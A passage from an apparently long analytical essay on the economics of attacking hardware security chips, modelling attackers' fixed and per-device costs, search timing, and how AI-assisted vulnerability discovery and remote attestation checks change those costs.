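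Operators can still block compromised devices, as Anderson and Kuhn recommended for electronic wallets, and this can make Pd positive again. Blocking works only if the device needs something from the operator. A corrected design protects only devices made afterwards.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) separate discovery from repair in a model of attacks on AI systems. The defender tries to find the flaw before the attacker does and, if the attacker finds it first, tries to shorten the break-in. The attacker gives up searching when the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold. This threshold rises with the value of a working exploit and the productivity of the attacker's search, and falls as searching becomes more expensive.

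Because discovery time and repair time are multiplied, a slow repair requires much faster discovery. Suppose a defender who needs ten days for a repair can deter the attacker by finding flaws in an average of 100 days. If repairs take 100 days, the defender has to find flaws in an average of ten days, and if repairs take 1,000 days, in an average of one day. Even this may be too optimistic for permanent silicon, because Majumdar and Chavan assume that a defender who finds the flaw first can neutralise it, which may be impossible for chips that customers already own.

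AI tools that find flaws faster could affect both sides of the investment rule. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. If such tools halve F for the attacker and double Pd for the defender, the exploit's value and cost both halve, so the decision stays the same. With an unpatchable chip, F can fall while Pd barely changes, which makes the attack more attractive.

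Faster discovery has not yet clearly reduced attacks on software either. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined firms that received AI tools under a programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers were not using the additional flaws these firms found, and the number of zero-days at the firms did not change. Exploitation is rare, at about 0.23 vulnerabilities per firm per month, so the data could reveal only a large effect.

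### Devices in the attacker's own hands

Schechter and Smith's thief breaks into somebody else's system, where an intrusion detector or an employee may notice. But an attacker who has bought a chip can work on it in private, so the attack itself may carry almost no risk of exposure. Pd then depends mostly on what happens later, for instance when forged cards go on sale or a cloned key appears twice on a network.

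Information sharing also works less well when the person using the device benefits from the attack. A company that loses money to a thief has a reason to report the theft, but a viewer with a pirate TV card will probably keep quiet. The broadcaster bears the loss and may not have access to the altered device.

Private possession also changes the success rate, because the attacker can try again. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model repeated attempts on a single target. Each attempt has the same chance of success and the same cost, and the attacker decides in advance how many to pay for. For a gain of $10,000 and a cost of $1,000 per attempt, the attacker gives up if the chance of success is below about 9.5%. The attacker spends the most on moderately weak targets, with a success rate of about 24% per attempt,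 because further attempts on a stronger target are a poor investment and a weaker target requires fewer. The attacker never spends more than about 37% of the possible gain.

A failed attempt on hardware may also destroy the device. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10% of attempts with a language model fail because the supposed flaw does not exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. That is plausible when an attempt costs almost nothing. But if one in ten attacks ruins a $5,000 chip, the average cost per attack rises by $500, and the value of the exploit in the example falls from $750,000 to $700,000. The attacker also has to obtain the chips, so their price and scarcity affect both c and n.

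### Attackers who do not want money

Schechter and Smith model only thieves who avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, and they expect other adversaries to calculate differently. An insider usually commits one crime against one organisation, so the loot there can be compared directly with the cost to break. A competitor gains from the victim's losses and may look for weaknesses in how one company has configured its systems, even though the attack would work nowhere else. Terrorists, like thieves, can spread the fixed cost over many victims, but they value the damage itself and may care less about getting caught.

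The formula can include some of these motives. Becker counted "psychic" income as well as money, and Allodi and colleagues allow an attacker's revenue to consist of praise on hacker forums. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity, ideology and national security as further reasons to develop an exploit. The formula still applies to such attackers, but v is harder to estimate, as it is for governments that want unlicensed chips.

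Researchers are a special case because they may need only one successful break to publish. They can pay the full fixed cost for a single device and then give the method away, as happened with the academic results behind the French payment-card fraud. If a publication reduces a criminal's remaining fixed cost from $500,000 to $50,000, the example attack breaks even after seven devices instead of 67. Publication also helps owners by speeding up repairs, which raises Pd, but only if the manufacturer can patch the device.

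## When an attacker starts, waits or stops

The investment rule compares the value of an exploit with F, but an attacker has to decide before knowing what F will be. Kuhn could not have known that the Dallas chip would take him three months rather than three years, or that he would find a way in at all.

### A search of unknown length

We can include this uncertainty by treating discovery as a search. Each month costs k in wages, laboratory time and ruined samples, and has a chance h of producing a working attack. The search takes 1/h months on average, so

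expected fixed cost = k / h

If k is $100,000 and h is 2%, the average search takes 50 months and costs $5 million. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 35 months, but also a 13% chance of still searching after 100 months, having spent $10 million.

At the start of each month, the attacker compares the cost of that month with what it might bring, and continues as long as

h × value > k

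Here, "value" is what the exploit would be worth once found. In the example, it has to exceed the expected fixed cost of $5 million. Uncertainty about the length of the search therefore doesn't change the decision of an attacker who cares only about the average result and can afford a long search, but few criminal groups can afford one. A group with $2 million could pay for 20 months of searching and would have about a one-in-three chance of success. If the exploit were worth $6 million, the search would be profitable on average, but about two in three such groups would run out of money before finding it.

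Under this rule, an attacker with enough money who starts searching never has a reason to stop, because the chance of success is the same in month 60 as in month 1. In practice, an attacker who has found nothing after many months begins to suspect that there is nothing to find.

### Doubt about whether the chip can be broken

Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the chip can be broken with the available tools. If it can, each month of work has a 5% chance of success. A month still costs $100,000, and the exploit would be worth $6 million. If the attacker knew the chip was breakable, the attack would be a good investment, with an expected cost of $2 million.

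Each fruitless month is weak evidence that the chip can't be broken. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is breakable after t fruitless months is

p = 0.95ᵗ / (0.95ᵗ + 1)

Another month is worth its cost if p × 5% × $6 million is greater than $100,000, so p must be above one-third. p is 33.9% after 13 months and 32.8% after 14. The attacker therefore gives up after 14 months without success, having spent $1.4 million.

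The search was still a reasonable investment, because when it began it had about a 26% chance of success and an average profit of about $325,000.

### What an unbroken record shows

If the chip in this example is breakable, it has a 49% chance of surviving the whole search. A customer who knows only that the search failed should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the chip can be broken. A failed search is stronger evidence that the chip can't be broken if the exploit is worth more, because the attacker searches for longer. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

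| Value of the exploit | Attacker gives up after | Chance that a breakable chip survives | Chance that a surviving chip is breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | never starts | 100% | 50% |
| $6 million | 14 months | 49% | 33% |
| $12 million | 32 months | 19% | 16% |
| $24 million | 47 months | 9% | 8% |

A chip may therefore remain unbroken because attackers stopped looking or never started, rather than because it is strong. The amount of competent searching is a more useful measure than the number of years on sale, though outsiders seldom know it. A chip on sale for ten years may have faced only 14 months of serious work. The same caution applies to the long unbroken record of Microsoft's Xbox One games console.

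A failed search also shows only that the tools of its time found nothing. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw that the company found with an internal AI model in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers had already revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and testing projects had tested it with random inputs. EDK II is firmware, not a security chip, but a chip's clean record also doesn't rule out flaws that newer tools could find.

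Better tools can also lead an attacker to resume an abandoned search. If new equipment halves k to $50,000 after the 14 fruitless months, searching for up to 18 more months becomes worthwhile, even though the attacker still thinks the chip is more likely than not to be unbreakable.

### Reasons to wait

An attacker who expects cheaper tools may prefer to start later. Suppose an exploit is worth $750,000 today and would cost $500,000 to find, for a profit of $250,000. In a year, better tools will cut the cost by 30%, to $350,000, but the exploit's value will fall by 10%, to $675,000, because some of the chips will have gone out of use. Waiting would raise the profit to $325,000.

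But a rival may attack first and prompt the manufacturer to fix the flaw. If the chance of this is above 23%, the attacker does better to start now than to wait. The risk is significant when several groups have similar tools. Faisal reports that Google's AI and Anthropic's AI found the EDK II flaw independently.

Axelrod and Iliev advised thieves who already owned an exploit to start using it at once. If an attacker has not yet paid for an exploit, waiting also postpones the fixed cost and may reduce it.

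An attacker who waits loses less from a rival's success when nobody can patch the chip. The flaw remains exploitable, and if the rival publishes the method, the attacker can copy it at almost no cost. A rival who keeps the method secret, such as a pirate selling forged TV cards, may still take the best customers. Permanent flaws therefore weaken one of the main reasons to hurry, although a group that wants to sell the first working exploit still has to find it before others do.

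Waiting can also make an unprofitable attack profitable. An exploit worth $450,000 isn't worth finding for $500,000. A year later, with the same changes, it would be worth $405,000 and cost $350,000 to find. This is one reason to put an expiry date on a security rating.

### Costs already paid

Stopping doesn't recover money already spent on the search, so this sunk cost should play no part in later decisions. Before discovery, an attacker compares the value of the exploit with all of F. Afterwards, each attack only has to bring in more than its marginal cost plus expected penalty.

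The timing of a defence therefore matters. In the earlier example, an attacker paid $500,000 for an exploit worth $750,000. Each attack succeeded 90% of the time, a broken device was worth $10,000, and the marginal cost and expected penalty came to $1,500 per attack. Suppose the operator reduces the value of a broken device to $2,000. Each attack now earns an average of only $300, and with a 1% chance of exposure the exploit is worth $30,000. Nobody would pay $500,000 to find it, but an attacker who has already paid will carry on because each attack is still profitable on average. The same measure would have prevented the attack if the operator had introduced it before the search began and the attacker had known about it. To stop an attacker who already has the exploit, the operator would have to reduce the value of a broken device below about $1,670.

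Something similar can happen during the search. In the model, every month is a fresh draw, but a real team also makes progress, for example by mapping the part of the circuit that holds the key. Suppose a team expects to spend $600,000 on an exploit worth $750,000. After spending that sum, it learns that it needs another $400,000. The total of $1 million is more than the exploit is worth, so the team would not have started if it had known. It should still finish, because it can now get a $750,000 exploit for another $400,000. Some attacks will therefore occur even though their full fixed cost should have deterred them.

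An owner who no longer wants to use an exploit can sell it, and the price becomes the buyer's fixed cost. Because the seller's expenses are sunk, that price can be far below the cost of finding the exploit.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams studied how fixed costs affect attackers who already have a working exploit. They call these attackers "work-averse", meaning they avoid building a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough. Their model covers mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary computers and often get their exploits from a shared underground market.

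In the model, patches gradually reduce the number of computers that the old exploit can reach. A new exploit costs F and adds some computers that the old one can't reach. With N computers in total, each worth v, the attacker postpones the new exploit if

F / (N × v) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × added share

The added share is the additional fraction of all computers that the new exploit can reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. If two flaws affect the same version of the same program, the added share is zero, and any positive F is a reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits.

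They tested this on records from the security company Symantec. The regressions use about 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of successive attacks. The records contain 1,573 different signatures, although the paper's title refers to two million attack signatures. In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, this was true in about 20% of cases.

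The main exception supports the theory. Attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the code for the second was largely a rearrangement of the code for the first, so its fixed cost was close to zero. The results for server software were less clear because the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The data can't show why attackers behaved this way. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that only a few people may have had the skill to write exploits, or that attackers may have had trouble finding suppliers. They consider the first explanation hard to reconcile with competitive underground markets. Their full statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. They also collected the data in 2013, when writing an exploit took much more human effort than it does now.

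The same logic should apply to hardware, because a new attack on a chip also has a large fixed cost. If the manufacturer can't patch the vulnerability, the first exploit keeps working on every chip of that type. A second exploit for the same chip then has an added share of zero, so the attacker has no reason to pay for it. An exploit for a different chip becomes more attractive when λ is close to zero, because the income from it would last longer. But the comparison is limited. The model treats the cost of keeping an exploit in use as negligible, which is often false for attacks that require work on each chip. Also, someone who wants to break a particular chip can't choose the easiest target from thousands of programs, as a mass attacker can.

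Hardware attackers aren't always slow to change exploits. Allodi and colleagues contrast web attackers with attackers of chip-and-PIN cards, who quickly update their small set of exploits. Banks can block cards and change their checks, so an old method may stop paying sooner. Whether attackers keep reusing old exploits probably depends more on how fast the defender responds than on whether the target is hardware or software.

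### Cheaper discovery and smaller targets

In the model of Carlini and colleagues, as in Witteman's, the smallest group worth attacking is F / (v − c) devices, where F is the fixed cost of the attack, v is the value of each device to the attacker, and c is the added cost of attacking each one. If each device brings in $50 after its own costs, an exploit that costs $500,000 needs 10,000 devices to break even, and one that costs $5,000 needs 100.

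From this, Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025 that language models would lead attackers to find thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users each, instead of one difficult flaw in a product with millions. They also expected models to read each victim's files and tailor the demand for money, which would raise v and further reduce the number of victims an attacker needs.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about poorly maintained systems. The fixed costs it lists include reverse engineering, building the exploit and checking that it works, none of which depends much on the number of users. Many of the neglected systems it covers are embedded ones, small computers built into other equipment, so the prediction already applies to some hardware products.

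Vulnerability researchers have made a similar shift. The large US firms in Project Glasswing had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws, but outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that researchers who had worked only on these firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were no less likely to remain active. In the search model, the firms had reduced h for everyone else by finding the flaws first. The finding covers only researchers, but criminals have the same reason to search where the chance of success is higher.

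The 2025 forecast was too cautious about popular software. Carlini and colleagues considered the models of the time less capable than human experts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that by April 2026 Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

### What AI systems spend to find a flaw

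The Anthropic team's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, closely resembles the search model. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $50 figure leaves out the failed runs, as published attack costs usually do. If we count only that flaw as a success, k is at most $20 per run and h is one in a thousand, so the expected cost is up to $20,000. A search of the video software FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

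Other 2026 figures are much lower. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tested a system on 54 vulnerabilities in Java programs. With leading commercial models, the system exploited 37 to 41 of them at $66 to $74 each. With an openly available model, it exploited 35 at about $11 each. These vulnerabilities were known to exist, whereas an attacker searching a strong product doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

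Small models can help find flaws if someone has already narrowed the search. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which small models recovered much of the published analysis of several showcase flaws after the researchers had isolated the relevant code. Isolating that code is often a large part of the search, so the price of running a small model understates the cost of finding a flaw.

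F is the full cost of a working attack, so it also includes the cost of turning a flaw into one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes a flaw that the maintainers accept as genuine from one with a credible path to an attack, and argues that AI changes the cost of each security product differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Its advance in finding flaws on a fixed budget is harder to judge, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

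### Searching a chip's design

The most direct evidence on hardware concerns roots of trust, the components that check a machine's firmware when it starts and give other systems evidence that the firmware can be trusted. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, November 2026) reports using AI to search for security bugs in three open-source projects, including Caliptra, which is built into data-centre chips. One scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model. Across all the scans, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, though some are the same bug found in different runs.

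One scan of part of the hardware design of OpenTitan, a security chip, cost $146 and produced five findings, or about $29 per finding. The maintainers confirmed all five.

A single scan misses many bugs. On 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware, the system found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. Argon also cost less, averaging $31 per scan of the main firmware, compared with $180 for Flash. Five scans of the main firmware with the same model produced 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. As in the search model, another paid scan may find what the last one missed.

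These prices are far below the F of a physical attack, for several reasons. MacDonald and colleagues had the source code, while an attacker facing a closed design must first reconstruct it or extract the firmware. They tested their findings only in simulation. Some of the bugs are protections that the design lacks, and exploiting them would take additional physical work. Two expert reviewers agreed on only about half of the findings that both assessed, largely because one gave more weight to whether a bug was exploitable on its own.

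The complexity of modern chips also limits AI analysis. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), finding hidden flaws in packages that combine several dies remains a severe bottleneck, because current AI systems do not account for how the parts connect or which suppliers' parts should trust one another.

Designers can use the same tools before a chip goes to the factory. Three root-of-trust projects already run the system on proposed changes, and it has checked more than 800 changes in four months. This should reduce the chance that a new chip contains an easy flaw, which gives attackers less reason to start searching. Owners of older chips don't benefit from this if the flaw is in the silicon.

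### Work on physical samples

Many attacks on chips also require someone to obtain and prepare samples, set up laboratory equipment and repeat measurements. AI can help choose the next measurement, but its ability to read code doesn't replace the physical preparation.

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) automates one part of this work, the search for settings that make a running chip produce a useful error. On an encryption program, its two search methods needed a median of 25 and 52 attempts, which took 2.7 and 5.2 seconds. The faster of two standard optimisation methods took close to an hour. Across the tests that allowed a comparison, the new methods needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts.

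This comparison overstates the gain from better search, because the standard methods had to cover a much wider range of settings. The times also leave out the work of narrowing that range. The tests used three laboratory boards of the same model, and Hossain and colleagues assumed that someone had already developed a way to disturb the chip. On a protected commercial chip, that preparation could take far longer than the automated search.

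How much AI can reduce F depends on how much of F is analysis and how much is laboratory work. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop, with $600,000 for analysis and $400,000 for the laboratory. If AI makes the analysis ten times cheaper, F falls to $460,000. Even if the analysis were free, F would still be $400,000. If the laboratory instead accounted for 80% of F, free analysis would reduce F by only one-fifth.

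Better analysis can also reduce laboratory costs by showing where to look. In two trials by Hossain and colleagues, a language model's advice cut the attempts needed to find the right moment for a disturbance, from 129 to 18 in one trial and from 205 to 84 in the other.

AI could save an attacker more by finding an attack that needs no laboratory. If the best physical attack costs $1 million and AI finds a firmware flaw that someone can exploit for $50,000, the cost to break the chip falls to $50,000.

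## What sets the cost of each further device

Once an attack works, repeating it on another device may cost almost nothing or take a specialist most of a working day. This marginal cost, c, largely determines whether attackers can target a whole product line or only a few valuable devices.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, a scalable attack satisfies

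C(2N) < 2 × C(N)

and a non-scalable attack satisfies

C(2N) = 2 × C(N)

Mass email fraud is scalable because sending twice as many messages costs little more, whereas a fraud that requires an hour of research on each victim is non-scalable.

Read strictly, the first condition covers every attack with a fixed cost, since F + 2cn is always less than 2(F + cn). In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley requires C(2N) to be much less than 2 × C(N). A hardware attack may meet this condition only for small numbers of devices. For example, Christopher Tarnovsky broke a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys in PCs. According to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), this took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, but he could then get into a chip in six or seven hours. Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks Security Of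 Widely Used Computer Chip* puts the microscope time at $350 an hour, so c would be about $2,450 if all seven hours needed the microscope. Doubling the number of chips from 10 to 20 would raise the total cost by 11%, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise it by 92%. The total marginal cost equals the fixed cost at F / c devices, which is about 80 here.

Herley illustrates the difference in reach with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the targeted attacker needs

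yield ratio × value ratio ≥ reach ratio

Yield is the share of targets on whom the attack works, and value is the average amount taken from each victim. The first two ratios divide the targeted attacker's figure by the mass attacker's, and the reach ratio does the reverse.

Herley doubts that a higher success rate can close the gap. In one experiment, personal details raised the success rate of fraudulent emails from 16% to 72%, only 4.5 times as high. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average. Such victims can be found only if a few targets hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average.

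The spam example makes the targeted attacker's handicap look larger than it is. At the yield Herley quotes for pharmacy spam, eight sales per 100 million messages, the campaign would have made 28 sales of $100 each. A targeted attacker could match that by persuading 28 of the 386 people, or about 7%. Herley accepts that this is possible when yields are very low. But he argues that mass attackers push down the price of whatever they steal, while the targeted attacker's cost per victim stays the same.

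A bank's security module is a good target for an attack that costs a lot per device, because one key may generate the PINs of millions of customers. Pay-TV cards are poor targets for such an attack because they are all worth about the same, so an attacker who had to spend $2,450 on each could not increase the return by choosing more valuable cards.

Finding the valuable devices may also be expensive. Suppose one stolen phone in 10,000 holds a large cryptocurrency balance, and a thief must find such a balance on one in every 20 phones attacked to cover the laboratory costs. By Herley's formula, the thief needs an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among the valuable phones as among the rest. Without such a sign, most of the valuable phones are safe even if the attack works on all of them.

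### The sum of all defences

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks a large population faces the sum of everybody's defences, because the attack has to be profitable on average. The rule security engineers often cite, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, is therefore wrong for such an attacker. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

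How a designer distributes secrets determines which rule applies to a chip. If every device has its own key and each extraction takes separate work, the attacker's total work is the sum of the work for each device. The weakest-link rule applies to the whole product line if all devices share one key, because the attacker then needs to break only the easiest device.

Language models are making some of the work on each target cheaper. Carlini and colleagues used them to search half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, and found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool. That is cheap for an attacker who already controls someone's computer, but much too expensive for spam. In Herley's campaign, personal details that multiplied the yield by 4.5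 would be profitable only if they added less than about three thousandths of a cent per message. In attacks on chips, language models help the attacker choose targets and use what is stolen, but they don't change the laboratory work on each device.

### Four causes of marginal cost

Hardware attacks differ mainly in how much of the work the attacker must repeat for each further device. The table ranks four cases from least to most repeated work, with a fixed cost of $200,000 for each. The first three marginal costs are assumptions for illustration, and the last comes from Tarnovsky's figures.

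| What the attacker has | Work on each further device | c | Total for 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret shared by all devices | Copy the secret | $1 | $210,000 |
| A software flaw | Run the exploit | $5 | $250,000 |
| A repeatable non-invasive attack | Handle the device briefly | $20 | $400,000 |
| An invasive attack | Six or seven hours in a laboratory | $2,450 | $24.7 million |

The order of the first two can change, since forged cards cost money to make and post, while a software exploit may travel over a network for less than a cent. The operator can also replace a shared secret. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe pay-TV cards that contained many keys and variations of the encryption algorithm. The broadcaster switched between them every few weeks, and the card did not use a new variation until a signed message activated it. An attacker who only listened to the card could not collect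 later secrets in advance and had to return to it after each switch.

A non-invasive attack may take seconds, but somebody has to bring the equipment and the device together. Herley counts physical attacks that require proximity as non-scalable because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. This holds when the attacker must go to the victims. But a viewer who wants free channels will bring or post the card to the pirate, and a company that wants to unlock its own processors may have thousands in one building. In these cases c can be low even though the attack is physical.

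Failures raise the cost of each device that the attacker does break. Let a be the cost of one attempt, s the chance that it succeeds, and d the price of replacing a ruined device. If every failure destroys the device, the average cost of each success is

c = [a + (1 − s) × d] / s

If each attempt costs $2,450 (a) and 80% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $3,070 with a $10 chip and about $8,060 with a $20,000 chip. At a 50% success rate, the figures rise to $4,910 and $24,900. The attacker would then also need 200 devices to get 100 working results, which may limit the attack more than money does if the devices are scarce. Tarnovsky went through many chips and needles, according to Dark Reading. Those he used up while developing the attack count toward the fixed cost F, not the marginal cost c.

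Even a successful attack may destroy the device. That hardly matters to an attacker who wants a key to use elsewhere, but it makes the attack useless to one who wants the processor to keep running.

### Does a hardware attack need a software flaw to scale?

In *When Hardware Attacks scale*, Witteman argues that people underrate hardware security because software attacks need little equipment and are easy to repeat, but that a hardware attack can make a software attack possible. Suppose a manufacturer keeps a device's firmware secret. An attacker uses a slow, expensive hardware attack to extract it from one sample, studies it, and finds a flaw that anyone can exploit through software. The hardware work is then part of the fixed cost F, and the marginal cost c is only the cost of running the exploit. A company that neglects hardware security because each physical attack reaches only one device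 may therefore expose all its devices.

At least one certification scheme for trusted execution environments uses the same division. These environments are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. According to slides by Lavatelli, the scheme makes no assumption about the attacker's equipment or skill during identification, and the attacker may destroy several devices. During exploitation, the attacker only runs malicious software, remotely or on the device.

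Some recent attacks on the trusted execution environments in servers need no software flaw. Processors with these environments produce attestation reports, signed statements that remote customers use to check what code a machine is running and whether its protections are active. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the attestation key from Intel servers with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes two related attacks that don't rely on a software bug, one costing about $1,000 and the other under $50. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for the older $1,000 attack.

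These equipment prices, like the $300 for Kuhn's attack on the Dallas chip, leave out labour, so they are closer to what a later attacker would pay once the attack has been published.

The attack scales because its result is easy to copy. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted key to sign false reports for any processor, including machines with no protection at all. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million. Its participating machines all shared one master key, so breaking a single machine was enough to obtain it. A hardware attack can therefore scale without a software flaw if it yields a secret that works elsewhere. Repeating the attack is still a software task, because the attacker only has to sign more false reports with the stolen key.

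The key does not give access to the data on every server, though. In the threat model of *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attacker can make a machine at home look as if it belongs to a trusted organisation, but cannot touch the organisation's real machines. Reading the data on one of those still requires access to a guarded building, which may cost far more than the equipment. The number of devices, n, therefore means something different for impersonation than for data theft, because one key can support any number of false identities, while stealing data directly from protected servers takes a separate physical attack on each.

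Operators can also make a stolen key less useful by accepting reports only from particular processors in known, secure locations, a defence that Chuang and colleagues describe. A key taken from an unlisted machine is then useless, so the attacker has to reach a listed one. This raises c for each false identity without changing the processor, which matters because Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with an update.

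### Which cost to raise

The attacker's total cost is F + cn, where F is the fixed cost, c is the marginal cost per device, and n is the number of devices. Adding a dollar to F raises the total by one dollar, while adding a dollar to c raises it by n dollars. The two have the same effect on an attacker who needs only one device, but for one who needs 100,000, the extra dollar on c adds $100,000.

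The defender's costs can also be fixed or per-device. Suppose a manufacturer will sell a million chips and has $1 million to spend on security. It could pay for a design review that adds $2 million to the attacker's fixed cost, F, or put a $1 part in every chip that adds $200 to the attacker's cost per device, c. The review adds $2 million to the cost of an attack regardless of how many chips the attacker needs. The part adds $1,000 for a spy agency that needs five chips, $2 million for an attacker who needs 10,000, and $20 million for pirates who need 100,000.

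A manufacturer that doesn't know how many devices its attackers need has another reason to raise the marginal cost c. An attacker can recover any fixed cost F if the number of devices n is large enough, but once c exceeds what breaking a device is worth, the attacker loses money however many they break. This is a realistic aim for cheap devices with individual keys, but much harder for a device that protects something worth millions.

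A high marginal cost also gives the attacker a reason to develop a different method. Someone who needs 10,000 devices at a c of $2,450 would spend $24.5 million attacking them, and so would pay nearly that much to develop an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat. Pay-TV pirates, for example, used invasive studies to prepare fast non-invasive attacks. Raising the c of one attack therefore protects against mass attackers only if attacks with a lower c are expensive to develop, meaning that their F is high.

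Evidence from criminal markets also suggests that fixed costs can limit large attacks. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined an underground market where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000, and found that high prices hinder their use at scale. A seller can supply the same exploit to many criminals, but each buyer must recover the price from a separate set of victims. Several small buyers are therefore more sensitive to the fixed cost F than one gang attacking the same total number of computers. The data concern software, where the marginal cost c is usually tiny, and prices may also be high because sellers offer some exploits to only a few customers.

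### A game with checks on each device

*Strategic Remote Attestation* (Roy, Kadir and colleagues, 2021) includes both fixed and marginal attack costs in a game between an attacker and a defender who checks devices remotely. The devices fall into classes, and one exploit works on every device in a class. The attacker pays F once per class and c for each device attacked. The defender chooses the probability p of checking each device, and a check detects a compromised device with probability μ. If the defender detects the compromise, the attacker loses K and the defender restores the device. Otherwise the attacker gains v.

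The average profit from attacking one device, before fixed cost, is

v − c − p × μ × (v + K)

An attacker who already has the exploit attacks every device for which this is positive, that is, every device with

p < (v − c) / [μ × (v + K)]

The attacker then adds up the profits from those devices and develops the exploit only if the sum is greater than F.

The midpoints of the ranges in Roy and colleagues' simulation are v = 30, K = 30, c = 2, F = 27.5 and μ = 70%. If all devices in a class are alike, the defender can deter the attack by checking each one with the following probability.

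| Devices sharing one exploit | Checking probability that deters the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 33.9% |
| 5 | 53.6% |
| 10 | 60.1% |
| 100 | 66.0% |

For a single device, the fixed cost provides nearly all the deterrence. As the class of devices sharing an exploit grows, the required probability approaches 66.7%, the level at which attacking a device would be unprofitable even for someone who already had the exploit. With ten devices, adding 10 to F lowers the required probability by 2.4 percentage points, while adding 10 to c lowers it by 23.8. Splitting the ten devices into two classes that need separate exploits would lower it from 60.1% to 53.6%.

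The defender gains by committing to a checking rate before the attacker decides whether to attack. In the ten-device example, a check costs the defender 5, so checking every device all the time costs 50. Committing to the 60.1% rate costs about 30 and still deters the attack, while never checking would lead to losses of 300. But once the attacker has stayed away, the defender would like to skip the checks and save the 30. If the attacker expects this, deterrence fails. The defender therefore has to make the commitment believable, for instance by automating the checks.

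Roy and colleagues simulated 50 devices in five classes. Their best strategy outperformed both no checks and the best single checking rate for all devices, because neither deterred the attacker. It also outperformed constant checks, because it cost less. The simulation used random values, so the result shows that the method can help, but not how much it would save in a real network. The team also tested a software check on two small applications. Its detection rate and running time both rose roughly in proportion to the amount of memory it covered.

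Physical attacks can lower the detection rate, μ. In the ten-device example, even constant checks fail to deter the attacker if μ falls below about 42%. An attacker who has extracted an attestation key and can sign false reports might push μ well below that, unless the defender can tell which machine produced a report.

### Who pays for the stronger defence

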